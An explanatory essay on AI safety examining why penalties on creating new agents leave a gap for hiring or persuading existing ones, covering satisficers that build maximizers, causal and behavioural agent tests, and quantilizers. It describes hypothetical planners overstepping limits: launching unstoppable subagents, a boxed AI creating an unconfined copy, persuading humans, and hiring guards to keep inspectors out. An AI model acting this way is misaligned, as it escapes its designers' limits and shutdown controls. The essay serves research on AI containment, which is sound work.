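# Hiring and Recruiting Existing Agents as a Gap in Penalties on Creating New Ones

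## What is a penalty on creating agents meant to prevent?

A creation penalty is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that choose plans, called planners here. It lowers the score of any plan that would create new agents, in order to keep a limited system limited. An agent here is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. People are agents, and organisations and some computer programs may be too.

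Suppose somebody asks a planner to get one car painted pink by Friday. The planner could buy paint, book a spray booth and do nothing more. It could also write and launch a new program that pursues the pink car by every available means and never stops. Or it could hire twenty contractors, including painters, a courier for spare paint, guards for the garage and a lawyer to handle complaints. Either the program or the contractors would make a pink car slightly more certain, but with far more effort than the request called for. The creation penalty discourages the planner from launching the program but not from hiring the contractors, because they existed before it began.

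### Mild optimization

The pink car example comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong that was first published on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. A mild optimizer paints the car well enough and stops, without pushing for the best possible result. The entry distinguishes this from low impact. A low-impact planner tries to change little besides the car, but it may try as hard as it can to eliminate its side effects, which would tend to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. A mild optimizer puts less pressure on the measure, so a flaw does less damage.

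*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal argument for limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes. The argument concerns a system that maximizes a proxy, a written-down stand-in for what people value. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable maximizer brings about catastrophe. With the same imperfect proxy but tight enough constraints on its capabilities, the system can do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. In practice, the benefit depends on the constraints continuing to hold as the system acts, and a constrained planner can get around them by launching an unconstrained one.

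A planner can still take extreme measures when its goal is capped. If the score is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a second pink car adds nothing, but the planner still cannot be sure of the first. It will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If a little more energy always gives a slightly better chance, the planner will use all the energy it can get. The guards and the lawyer make sense because each makes success slightly more likely.

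A satisficer can still run into the problem. It accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold, say 0.95. The paint and the spray booth clear it, but so does a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the modest plan. "Build a maximizer and let it handle the car" also clears the threshold.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gave the argument in one line. Write U for the score and E for its expected value:

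E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes one with a lower expected U. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would meet its threshold, a maximizer given the same task would meet it too. For a satisficer that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be much simpler than working through the strategy.

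The inequality shows only that a satisficer may take this step, not that it will. Readers of the post pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. One of them gave an example in which a satisficer does need to change. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse in order to receive ten. She knows that as a satisficer she will accept the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself. The example assumes a planner that judges each move separately. A planner that chose a whole strategy in advance could follow the better one without changing its own code.

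Another reader proposed building contentment into the score itself, for instance by giving 1 for eight to eleven paperclips and 0 for any other number. A planner that built a paperclip maximizer would then score badly. This is a fair reply to the post's title, and Armstrong conceded that much of the disagreement was over what "satisficer" means. But the danger remains, because the planner could still build a machine that maximizes the probability of staying within that range. As in the pink car example, that machine would keep trying to add decimal places to the probability.

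A penalty on creating agents is meant to address a risk that remains even when an agent can't change its own code. A satisficer with locked code could still build a maximizer. More generally, a planner could cause the same trouble through a subagent, meaning an agent it builds to carry out its goal. The subagent may also keep working after the satisficer has what it wanted.

### Approving one's own way of choosing, and approving only that

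A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if a system that uses it can approve building another system that chooses the same way. It is reflectively stable if the system approves only successors of that kind. LessWrong's *reflective stability* and an entry on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work, both give this stronger condition. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer can approve a maximizer as well as another satisficer. An AI system that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because under ordinary circumstances it will build only other systems that care about paperclips. Stability can therefore preserve a bad goal, but designers of mild planners want it because it would also preserve mildness.

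The same difficulty arises in policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines guarantees that the United States might offer about what its AI systems will refuse to help with. A guarantee about one system is worth little if that system helps develop a successor without it, so each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. The paper expresses doubt that developers could make this persist over many generations, since steering even one is already hard. It adds that the scheme would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change the goals of AI systems, which many researchers regard as a precondition for safety.

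A LessWrong entry says that when a mild planner constructs a second AI system that optimizes hard, this should not count as mild, however little effort it takes, though constructing a mild system could. The same requirement covers "daemons", which are optimizers that arise inside the planner or in its surroundings. If a planner deliberately lets a daemon form, the daemon's optimizing power should count against the planner, which should then reject the plan as optimizing too hard. The entry considers the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better end of a set of ordinary actions, a partial advance because it does not treat building a stronger optimizer as just another acceptable plan.

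However, nobody has a good way to measure optimizing power, and counting agents looks easier. The entry's example is a thermostat, which pushes one part of the world towards one temperature. It does a small amount of optimization without being a full agent, and a planner could add any number of such devices.

### The creation penalty and its formula

A creation penalty has three parts:

- an agent test, which is a procedure, causal or behavioural, for deciding whether a system is an agent;
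- a baseline, the imagined world with which the planner compares its plan, usually one in which it does nothing;
- a charging rule, which makes the plan pay for each agent that exists under the plan but not under the baseline.

In symbols:

score(plan) = V(plan) − λ × N(plan)

Here V is the value of the task as the plan would accomplish it, N is the number of agents that would exist only under the plan, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per agent. The formula is a reconstruction of an idea that safety researchers have discussed widely, not a quotation from one paper.

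Suppose V is 100 times the probability of a pink car and λ is 20. Buying paint and booking the booth succeeds with probability 0.95 and creates no agents, so it scores 95. Launching the relentless program succeeds with probability 0.999 but adds one agent, so it scores 99.9 − 20 = 79.9. A planner that maximizes the score now avoids the program, and so does a satisficer with a threshold of 90. Hiring the twenty contractors also succeeds with probability 0.999, but they appear in the baseline, so N is zero and the plan scores 99.9. The maximizing planner hires them, and the satisficer may.

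The closest published idea is a suggestion in Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper about AI systems that let people switch them off. Holtman simulated a planner that builds petrol cars until somebody presses a stop button. The planner could add a second assembly line run by a subagent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it, and both kinds of subagent took the same resources to build. One version of the planner had no preference between them, while a version with an extra penalty term chose the subagent that people could stop. The penalty term did not work for a line making only engines, because the score that applied after the button press counted only complete cars, so continuing to make engines did not lower it.

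Holtman's suggested fix is to subtract reward whenever the world contains a subagent that the planner originally created and that nobody can stop. This penalty is narrower than the formula above because it exempts subagents with a working off switch. It also depends on who made the subagent, whereas the formula depends only on whether the agent would have existed anyway. Holtman warns that "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" both need definitions with as few loopholes as possible, and that defining shutdown is already a hard problem. Comparing with a baseline removes the need to determine who created an agent, but it also penalizes some agents that the planner never designed. For example, if two of the contractors use their wages to found a company, and the agent test counts companies, the formula penalizes the plan.

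The size of λ also matters. Holtman tried a penalty of 10,000 on any change to the planner's own reward function, and saw two dangers in making such a penalty too large. The planner may devote resources to guarding against remote hazards, such as giant meteorites. It also becomes easy to blackmail. An attacker who threatens to trigger the penalty unless the planner hands over two cars will get the cars, even if the threat is not very credible. A very large λ would plausibly bring the same trouble, since anyone able to launch a program in response to the plan could threaten to do so unless the planner met their demands.

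*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), also by Holtman, describes a design that measures agents' power instead of counting them. An interlock estimates the combined power of a planner and its subagents, and shuts the planner down if the projected total exceeds a ceiling. Ideally, this happens before the planner has finished building its first subagent. If a subagent is already running, the interlock stops the planner but the subagent keeps running. The subagent probably has no interlock of its own, because adding one would not have improved the planner's score. The paper describes the general problem of stopping subagents as unsolved, which is much of the reason to penalize planners for creating them.

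### Is an employee a subagent?

People who worked on subagents saw early that the category had no clear boundary. Armstrong's 2015 LessWrong post *The subagent problem is really hard* starts with the point that turning off an AI system achieves little if it has already made others to carry on. The post then shows how creating subagents defeats other restrictions. A planner with a limit on computing time can build a subagent without the limit, and an AI system confined to a box can stay there while plotting to create an unconfined copy of itself. Armstrong then turns to the difficulty of defining a subagent, asking "Is a corporation a subagent?" and, a little later, "Is an employee or a seduced human a subagent?"

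The post leaves both questions open. The best definition Armstrong had found was a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, something that would divert an approaching meteor where a rock would not. An employee meets that definition, but Armstrong worried that a planner could build machines that fail it, by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. The post therefore leans towards limiting a planner's influence, whoever exerts it. *Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) calls an imperfect definition an excuse to create subagents that skirt its limits. One reader replied that humans create subagents all the time, by sending other people on errands.

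The planner can hire contractors for errands without clever engineering or disguise. The penalty fails even if the test correctly classifies every contractor as an agent, because contractors who also exist in the baseline add nothing to the penalty. Holtman's 2019 paper describes a case of this kind for a different purpose. The planner starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, and the engines go into the planner's cars. The subsidies will probably end when somebody presses the stop button. Holtman asks whether the planner may disband the club, and whether it must stop the members from founding another with their own money. A creation penalty would add nothing for the members, though it might add one λ for the club if the test classifies a club as an agent.

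*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists working through people and building helpers as separate ways around a restriction. In its example, the makers of a powerful robot draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could build a helper from some of its own parts, since nobody forbade a different robot to leave, or it could persuade a human to carry out detailed instructions in exchange for a promise of power later. A penalty on creating agents would apply to building the helper but not to persuading the human. The paper takes no position on whether AI will cause extinction, and the robot is an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often either route would work.

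Recruiting means getting an existing agent to serve a plan through pay, orders or persuasion. A planner can direct, empower or coordinate the existing agents it recruits. Directing an agent means determining what it does, through orders or conditions on pay, as when the planner tells a guard to let nobody near the wet paint. Empowering an agent means giving it money, tools, knowledge or access, whether or not the planner also directs it, as when the courier receives a company credit card. Coordinating means arranging the work of several agents so that they achieve together what none would alone, as when the planner staggers twenty contractors' shifts so that the garage is never empty.

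## Why does the penalty charge nothing for hiring?

Hiring a contractor adds nothing to the creation penalty, because the contractor also exists in the baseline. A better test of what counts as an agent doesn't close this gap. Hiring still adds no penalty under two careful tests, one based on causes and one on behaviour, and the causal test can even reward a planner for winning people over.

### The causal test

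*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a step-by-step test for agency based on the idea that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A system counts as an agent if its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, would change in that case. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

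The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so it chooses right.

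Three object-level variables describe one round: the mouse's choice D, its position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. D affects X, and X affects U. Each variable also has a mechanism variable, written M(D), M(X) or M(U), which fixes how it depends on its causes. M(X) is how slippery the ice is, M(U) is the probability that the cheese is in each place, and M(D) is the mouse's rule for choosing.

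The distinction is easiest to see if the mouse plays many rounds. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, that changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adjust. The mouse can learn about a change to the odds for every round, which is a change to a mechanism.

The test has four steps:

1. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable and record which others respond. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows this changes its rule. That gives an arrow from M(U) to M(D). Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side has the same effect, which gives an arrow from M(X) to M(D).
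2. Pick out the terminal arrows, which show what the mouse wants for its own sake. A terminal arrow survives when the variable at its start loses its effects on everything downstream, and disappears when the choice loses its effects. The arrow from M(U) is terminal. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, and the mouse stops adjusting its rule if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from M(X) is not terminal, because a mouse whose position has no bearing on the cheese has no reason to care about the ice.
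3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Here D is a decision and U is a utility.
4. Group the decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through a chain. Each group is one agent. D and U form a single group, which is the mouse.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions, including that agents choose the best action in every situation they could face and do not switch between equally good rules without a reason.

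According to the paper, the method "reliably classifies humans as agents", because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and an experimenter can tell them. Machines are harder to classify. If a heater is rewired to cool the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The paper treats software trained by trial and error in the same way. Once training has ended and the policy is frozen, the software generally does not count as an agent, but the whole training process does.

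Under a creation penalty, a finished program that a planner launches with a fixed policy may count as an agent only if the test also considers the planner's work in designing it. A contractor counts as an agent without that allowance. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its own definition of agency on this test, observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. A test loose enough to include software would probably also include a human contractor such as a painter.

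### The behavioural test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only what a system does, without any experiments on its surroundings. They compare two ways of describing it. A device is a set of reactions, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is something that pursues a goal, perhaps with mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

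P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + R)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system pursues some goal, averaged over possible goals. R is the probability of that behaviour if the system merely reacts, averaged over possible sets of reactions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run, it headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. A version of the test that allowed for occasional changes of goal classified it as an agent, but a device was the better explanation without that allowance.

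A recruited contractor resembles the triangle that changed course. Last week the contractor was painting vans for a dealership, and this week the job is to paint a car pink. In both weeks the contractor buys materials, drives around road closures and turns up on time, and this behavior is easier to explain by a goal than by a table of reactions. By the test, the contractor is therefore one agent whose goal has changed, and that agent would have existed without the planner. The paper tested only the triangle, so applying the test to contractors is an extension.

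The two tests can disagree about simpler systems. Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on actual behaviour may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock happens to do the ideal thing. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that any system with deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal. They doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and argues for looking at the mechanisms inside a system. These are serious objections to the test, but settling them would not create a penalty for hiring, because the penalty applies the same account of agency to the same contractor twice, whichever account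 is right.

### A contractor in the causal graph

*Discovering Agents* contains no example about hiring, so this one applies its method to a new case. A planner offers a contractor a bonus for each van that passes inspection. A van passes with probability 0.9 if the contractor works carefully and 0.3 if he works carelessly, and he values the extra time and trouble of careful work at $30. With a bonus of b dollars, he expects a net gain of 0.9b − 30 from careful work and 0.3b from careless work, so careful work is better whenever b is above 50. At $100, he expects $60 from careful work and $30 from careless work, so he works carefully.

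The object-level variables are the offer, the contractor's effort, whether the van passes, and the contractor's gain, which is the bonus less the trouble. The planner also has its own score, which depends on the van and the bonus. Suppose a new tax takes 60 per cent of every bonus. With a $100 bonus, the contractor's expected gain is now 0.9 × 40 − 30 = $6 from careful work and $12 from careless work, so a contractor who knows about the tax stops taking care. This gives an arrow from the mechanism of the gain to the contractor's rule for choosing effort. The arrow is terminal, because nothing lies downstream of the gain and the contractor would stop adjusting if effort affected nothing. Effort is therefore a decision and the gain is a utility, and together they form one agent, separate from the planner.

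In the baseline, the planner makes no offer, and the contractor works for the dealership or stays at home. The contractor still passes the test, because it depends on what somebody would do if the consequences changed, not on whether they are working. Since the contractor passes with or without the offer, the penalty is zero.

A penalty on new rules of behaviour, rather than on new people, would still not apply if the contractor sees the offer before starting work. The contractor already had the rule "take care when the bonus is above $50", and the plan only supplies a new input, the $100.

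A criterion called s-reachability, which determines whether one party's rule can matter to another party's best choice, can confirm this. The test adds an extra cause pointing into the offer, to represent the planner's rule for making offers. It then checks whether any open path leads from that cause to the contractor's gain, given what the contractor knows, which is the offer and their own effort. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for paths. Knowing a variable blocks a path that enters it by one arrow and leaves by another. If two arrows on the path meet at a variable, knowing that variable, or something it affects, opens the path. Every path from the extra cause enters the offer by one arrow and leaves by another, and the contractor knows the offer, so every path is blocked. The planner's rule is therefore not s-reachable from the contractor's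 choice of effort, and the contractor's best rule stays the same whatever rule the planner uses.

This result depends on the contractor learning the bonus before choosing how hard to work. Otherwise the contractor would have to guess the bonus, and the planner's policy would matter. The policy would also matter if the planner knew something relevant that the contractor did not. Suppose the planner offers a higher bonus for vans with hidden rust, which are harder to paint. Arrows from the planner's rule and from the rust now both lead to the offer, so seeing the offer opens a path between the rule and the rust. A high bonus is then a sign of rust, and the contractor's best response depends on how the planner sets bonuses. Hammond and colleagues have a similar example, in which a firm sees whether a worker went to university but not whether the worker is lazy. What the firm can infer from a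 degree depends on which workers choose to get one.

The result also depends on how rational the contractor is. Suppose the contractor responds well only to offers that the planner actually makes, and might do anything in response to other offers. Hammond and colleagues show that under this weaker standard the planner's policy can matter even when the contractor sees the offer. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents choose well in every situation. A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, raises the more practical doubt that people can change their whole policy after a single event, so the line between a new input and a new rule is often unclear. For example, a generous offer might lead a contractor to rethink their attitude to work. In all of these cases the contractor's rule may change, but the contractor still exists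 in the baseline.

### Why a persuaded ally can lower the count

A planner can also recruit somebody by changing what they want. Suppose it persuades a neighbour who has cared only about gardening to want the pink car for its own sake. In the baseline, the planner's utility is the pink car and the neighbour's is the garden, so there are two agents. After the persuasion, the neighbour's choices respond directly to anything that affects the pink car. If paint won't stick to the bodywork, for instance, the neighbour looks into vinyl wrap. Terminal arrows now run from the mechanism of the pink car to both parties' rules. The fourth step of the test groups everything that terminal arrows connect, so the count falls from two agents to one. This happens even if the neighbour still cares about gardening, because a chain of terminal arrows is enough to group the two.

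This too is an application of the method, but *Discovering Agents* contains a close parallel. In an "assistance game", a robot and a human share one utility, and the robot must work out what the human wants by watching. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and trace it to their Assumption 1, which requires each connected group of decisions and utilities to belong to exactly one agent. Two agents with a shared utility break the assumption, so the proof of correctness no longer applies. The researchers hope a future version will tell such agents apart, perhaps by using what each can remember.

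The merged neighbour therefore shows a fault in the procedure and doesn't mean that two people have literally become one. A planner could still benefit from this fault. If the penalty counts only newcomers, persuading the neighbour adds nothing to it. If a careless designer subtracts one total from the other, N is −1 and the planner receives a reward of λ for every convert.

The same fault affects the subagents the penalty is meant to deter. A program the planner builds to pursue the pink car also shares the planner's utility, so the procedure merges the two and detects no new agent. For the penalty to apply to the program, a designer would have to give it a separate utility variable, such as a score in its own memory.

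That fix is possible because the number of agents the test finds depends on which variables the modeller includes. They could treat "the car is pink" as an ordinary event with two utilities downstream of it, the planner's score and the neighbour's pleasure. Each utility then connects only to its owner's decisions, Assumption 1 holds, and the test finds two agents. If the modeller leaves out the score and the pleasure, the pink car becomes a shared utility and the test counts the two agents as one. This can happen even with a hired contractor whose pay depends on the car being pink, if the model omits the pay.

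Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. In one of their examples, the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits correctness. Another example is a learning system with one part that acts and another that predicts rewards. This system counts as two agents in a detailed model but only one in a coarser model, so a planner that built it might owe either 2λ or λ.

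*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related weakness. The procedure finds an agent only when the modeller includes mechanism variables, yet essentially the same situation can be described without them. A designer could partly fix this by convention, for example by requiring one standard set of variables for both worlds. The ally would then count as a separate agent, but so would the unpersuaded neighbour in the baseline, so the penalty for persuasion would be zero.

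### What the planner does when λ is 100

In an invented example, a planner is asked to repaint 60 vans by Friday. Its score is the number of vans it repaints minus any costs, measured in vans. Working alone with one spray booth, it can finish 4. It could build an optimizer, a program that would take over every booking system in town and finish all 60, or it could hire contractors, who would finish 50 for wages worth 8 vans. The designer has set λ at 100 and made sure that the test counts the optimizer as a separate agent.

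| Plan | Vans | Wages | New agents | Score without penalty | Score with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Build an optimizer | 60 | 0 | 1 | 60 | −40 |
| Hire contractors | 50 | 8 | 0 | 42 | 42 |

The penalty makes the planner hire the contractors instead of building the optimizer. The planner creates no agents, as the designer intended, but it still doesn't do the job on a small scale. Any λ above 18 makes hiring score higher than building, and raising it further, even to 1,000, doesn't change the planner's choice. To make working alone the best option, the designer would have to penalize the hiring plan itself by more than 38.

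The penalty works no better on a satisficer. Without it, a satisficer with a threshold of 30 might either build agents or hire people. The penalty leaves hiring as the only plan that clears the threshold, so the satisficer will hire.

### Would a stricter agent test help?

A designer might respond by making the agent test harder to pass. MacDermott and colleagues' measure suits this because it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. It is based on how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example there is no ice, and the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69,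 the maximum for a single choice between two options.

Suppose the penalty counts only systems that score above 0.5. A contractor who scores 0.6 in both worlds counts in both, and one who scores 0.19 in both counts in neither, so the difference is zero either way. A stricter test removes borderline cases from both counts, but the penalty for hiring is still zero unless being hired changes the contractor's score.

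That can happen, though not in a useful way. A bonus might turn a distracted contractor who scores 0.19 into a focused one who scores 0.69, and the planner would then incur the penalty λ. Hiring a contractor who was already focused would incur no penalty, so the most capable recruits would be exempt. Strict orders could also lower a score. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. A worker who follows a checklist line by line may look like the triangle turning at walls, which Orseau and colleagues' test classed as a device. If a planner gave its contractors such detailed instructions that they no longer passed the test, hiring them would reduce the number of agents. A higher threshold might also exempt some of the programs that the penalty is meant to discourage.

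Adding more conditions to the definition of an agent raises another problem, because whether a system meets them may depend on the observer's frame of reference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues this for a definition with four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper predicts that refining the definition won't change this. For example, there is no neutral answer to whether a contractor under orders is the source of their own actions.

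MacDermott and colleagues' measure could register hiring if the designer used it to measure how strongly each person's behaviour is aimed at the planner's goal. In the baseline, the contractor has no influence on the vans and scores exactly zero, as the researchers prove for any outcome a system cannot affect. Once hired, the contractor scores above zero. But the measure would then test whether someone is working towards the planner's goal rather than whether they are an agent. That makes it closer to a penalty for directing people, which is the subject of contract theory in economics.

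### Would a different baseline help?

Changing the baseline looks more promising, because the penalty misses contractors who already exist in the baseline. A designer could compare the plan with the moment before the planner starts, with a world in which nobody built the planner, or with one in which the planner works alone, but the contractors exist in all three, so the penalty would still miss them.

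For contractors to count as new, the baseline would have to leave them out. If it left out everybody, every plan would receive a penalty of λ for every person on Earth. The total would be nearly the same for all plans, so it would have little effect on their ranking. That small effect would also be perverse, because a plan under which fewer people survived would receive a smaller penalty.

A designer could instead count only the agents in a particular place, such as the garage where the vans are. The penalty λ would then apply to contractors when they arrived, but also to a customer who dropped in to look at the vans, and it would miss a lawyer who worked on the project from home. Counting everybody who works for the plan, wherever they are, would avoid these errors. It would also turn the penalty into one on recruiting, and the designer would have to decide which kinds of help to include,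 such as whether to count the shop assistant who sells the paint.

### New copies of AI systems

Existing agents also include AI systems that are already running. If a planner sends a job to an AI system that would have been running anyway, the penalty is zero, as it is for hiring a contractor. Starting a new copy of the same system is closer to creation. The copy would not run in the baseline, so the formula applies a penalty of λ, provided that the test counts the copy as an agent separate from the planner. Both options may do the job equally well, so a large λ gives the planner a strong reason to look for a system that is already running.

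In practice, it can be hard to distinguish hiring an existing agent from creating a new one. A company that rents out an AI system may start new processes as demand rises, so an ordinary request can create a new copy without the planner knowing. Even when no new process starts, the request may open a new session with its own instructions and task, and a designer would have to decide whether that session is a new agent or an old one with a new job. This question rarely arises with a human contractor, who remains one person however many customers they take on.

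## Does drawing plans from ordinary human behaviour limit harmful hiring?

A planner could also stay mild without counting agents, by choosing only among plans that people might plausibly carry out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea as the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design as a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing a score. For the job of repainting 60 vans by Friday, it would work like this:

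1. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability. Here, that is how often people would choose the plan if somebody asked them to get the vans repainted.
2. The planner ranks the plans by expected score.
3. Starting from the best plan, it works down the list until the plans it has kept have a total base probability of q, say 0.01.
4. It picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

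When q is 1, the planner simply imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything that people might do.

### The guarantee

Write γ(a) for the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Step 4 scales up the plans in the top slice so that their probabilities add to 1, which makes Q(a) equal to γ(a)/q. Plans outside the slice get zero, and a plan on the boundary gets something in between. So for every plan:

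Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, in any unit, with zero for a harmless plan. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the planner does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as a planner that copies people at random. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap achieves a higher expected score.

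### Why a quantilizer seldom builds an optimizer

Suppose one person in a million would respond to the van job by building an optimizer, one in ten would hire contractors, and the rest would work alone. Without a creation penalty, these plans score 60, 42 and 4. The top 1 per cent therefore consists of all the building, which has a base probability of 0.000001, and enough hiring to make up the remaining 0.009999. Sampling from this group, the quantilizer builds an optimizer with probability 0.0001 and hires contractors with probability 0.9999. A maximizer choosing among the same plans would always build.

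A satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a good way to satisfice. MIRI's answer to this worry is quantilizing, which draws plans from a base distribution such as ordinary human behaviour. Maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because handing the job to a maximizer can have a very low probability under the base distribution.

One objection is that the planner would do better, by its own score, to rewrite itself as a maximizer, because some of the plans it draws at random score less than the best one. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum post on the mathematics of random choice, responds by changing the goal. The planner treats its score U as a corrupted copy of the true value V. Its only information about the corruption is that the average gap between U and V, weighted by the base distribution, is small. It then looks for the way of choosing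 that does best in the worst case. Settling on one plan is dangerous because all the error might lie in that plan, and the best response is quantilizing.

A planner with this goal has no reason to remove the randomness. The post also proves a version of this result for planners that learn as they go. If the planner updates its goal in a prescribed way, adopting a different goal is never better by its original standard. This update is awkward to carry out because it depends on what the planner would have done in situations that never arose.

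The argument against building optimizers depends on the assumption that the average gap is small. Suppose an optimizer that took over every booking system in town would do damage worth a million vans, none of which shows up in U. If the average gap is at most one van, the base probability of building that optimizer is at most one in a million, and the quantilizer's probability of building it is at most one in 10,000.

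But a designer can't just assume that the gap is small. A base distribution learned from short descriptions of plans might give similar, substantial probabilities to "write a program to book spray booths" and "write a program that gets hold of every spray booth". The second program would score higher and could fill the whole top slice. It also matters whose behaviour the designer copies. Van painters may rarely build optimizers, but building them would look ordinary if the designer copied programmers who launch AI agents as part of their job.

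### How much hiring does the guarantee allow?

People hire each other all the time, so the cap doesn't limit hiring in general. It can limit harmful hiring, such as paying guards to keep safety inspectors out of the garage. The figures below are invented and use q = 0.01.

| What the planner does | Base probability per decision | Cap per decision | Most to expect in 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
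| Builds an optimizer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Hires anybody | 1 in 10 | none | 500 |
| Hires harmfully | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |

For hiring in general, the formula gives a cap of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. For harmful hiring, the cap is one in 1,000 per decision. Over 500 decisions, that allows an expected 0.5 harmful hires, compared with 0.005 if people made the same decisions. If the decisions are independent and each one reaches the cap, the chance of at least one harmful hire is about 39 per cent.

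The planner reaches these upper limits only if harmful hires score well enough to make the top slice. If bribing guards doesn't help get the vans painted, the planner may make harmful hires less often than people do. But the harmful hires that matter most are probably the ones that help with the job.

A larger q lowers the cap but also makes the planner less useful. To bring the expected number of harmful hires down to 0.01, the designer would have to set q at 0.5. In the van example, the planner would then draw from the better half of human plans, of which 80 per cent involve working alone and 20 per cent involve hiring, and would score about 12 on average instead of 42. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, finds more generally that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

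### Limiting harm without recognizing agents

The cap on harmful hiring is still an advantage over the creation penalty, which doesn't penalize hiring at all. A quantilizer doesn't need to test what counts as an agent, so it doesn't matter whether a contractor under strict orders is still an agent, or whether a new session of a rented AI system is a new one. The designer doesn't need to know which hires are harmful, because the inequality holds for every measure of harm, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the harm is rare or small when the planner draws from the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even for somebody who can't tell which apple is rotten.

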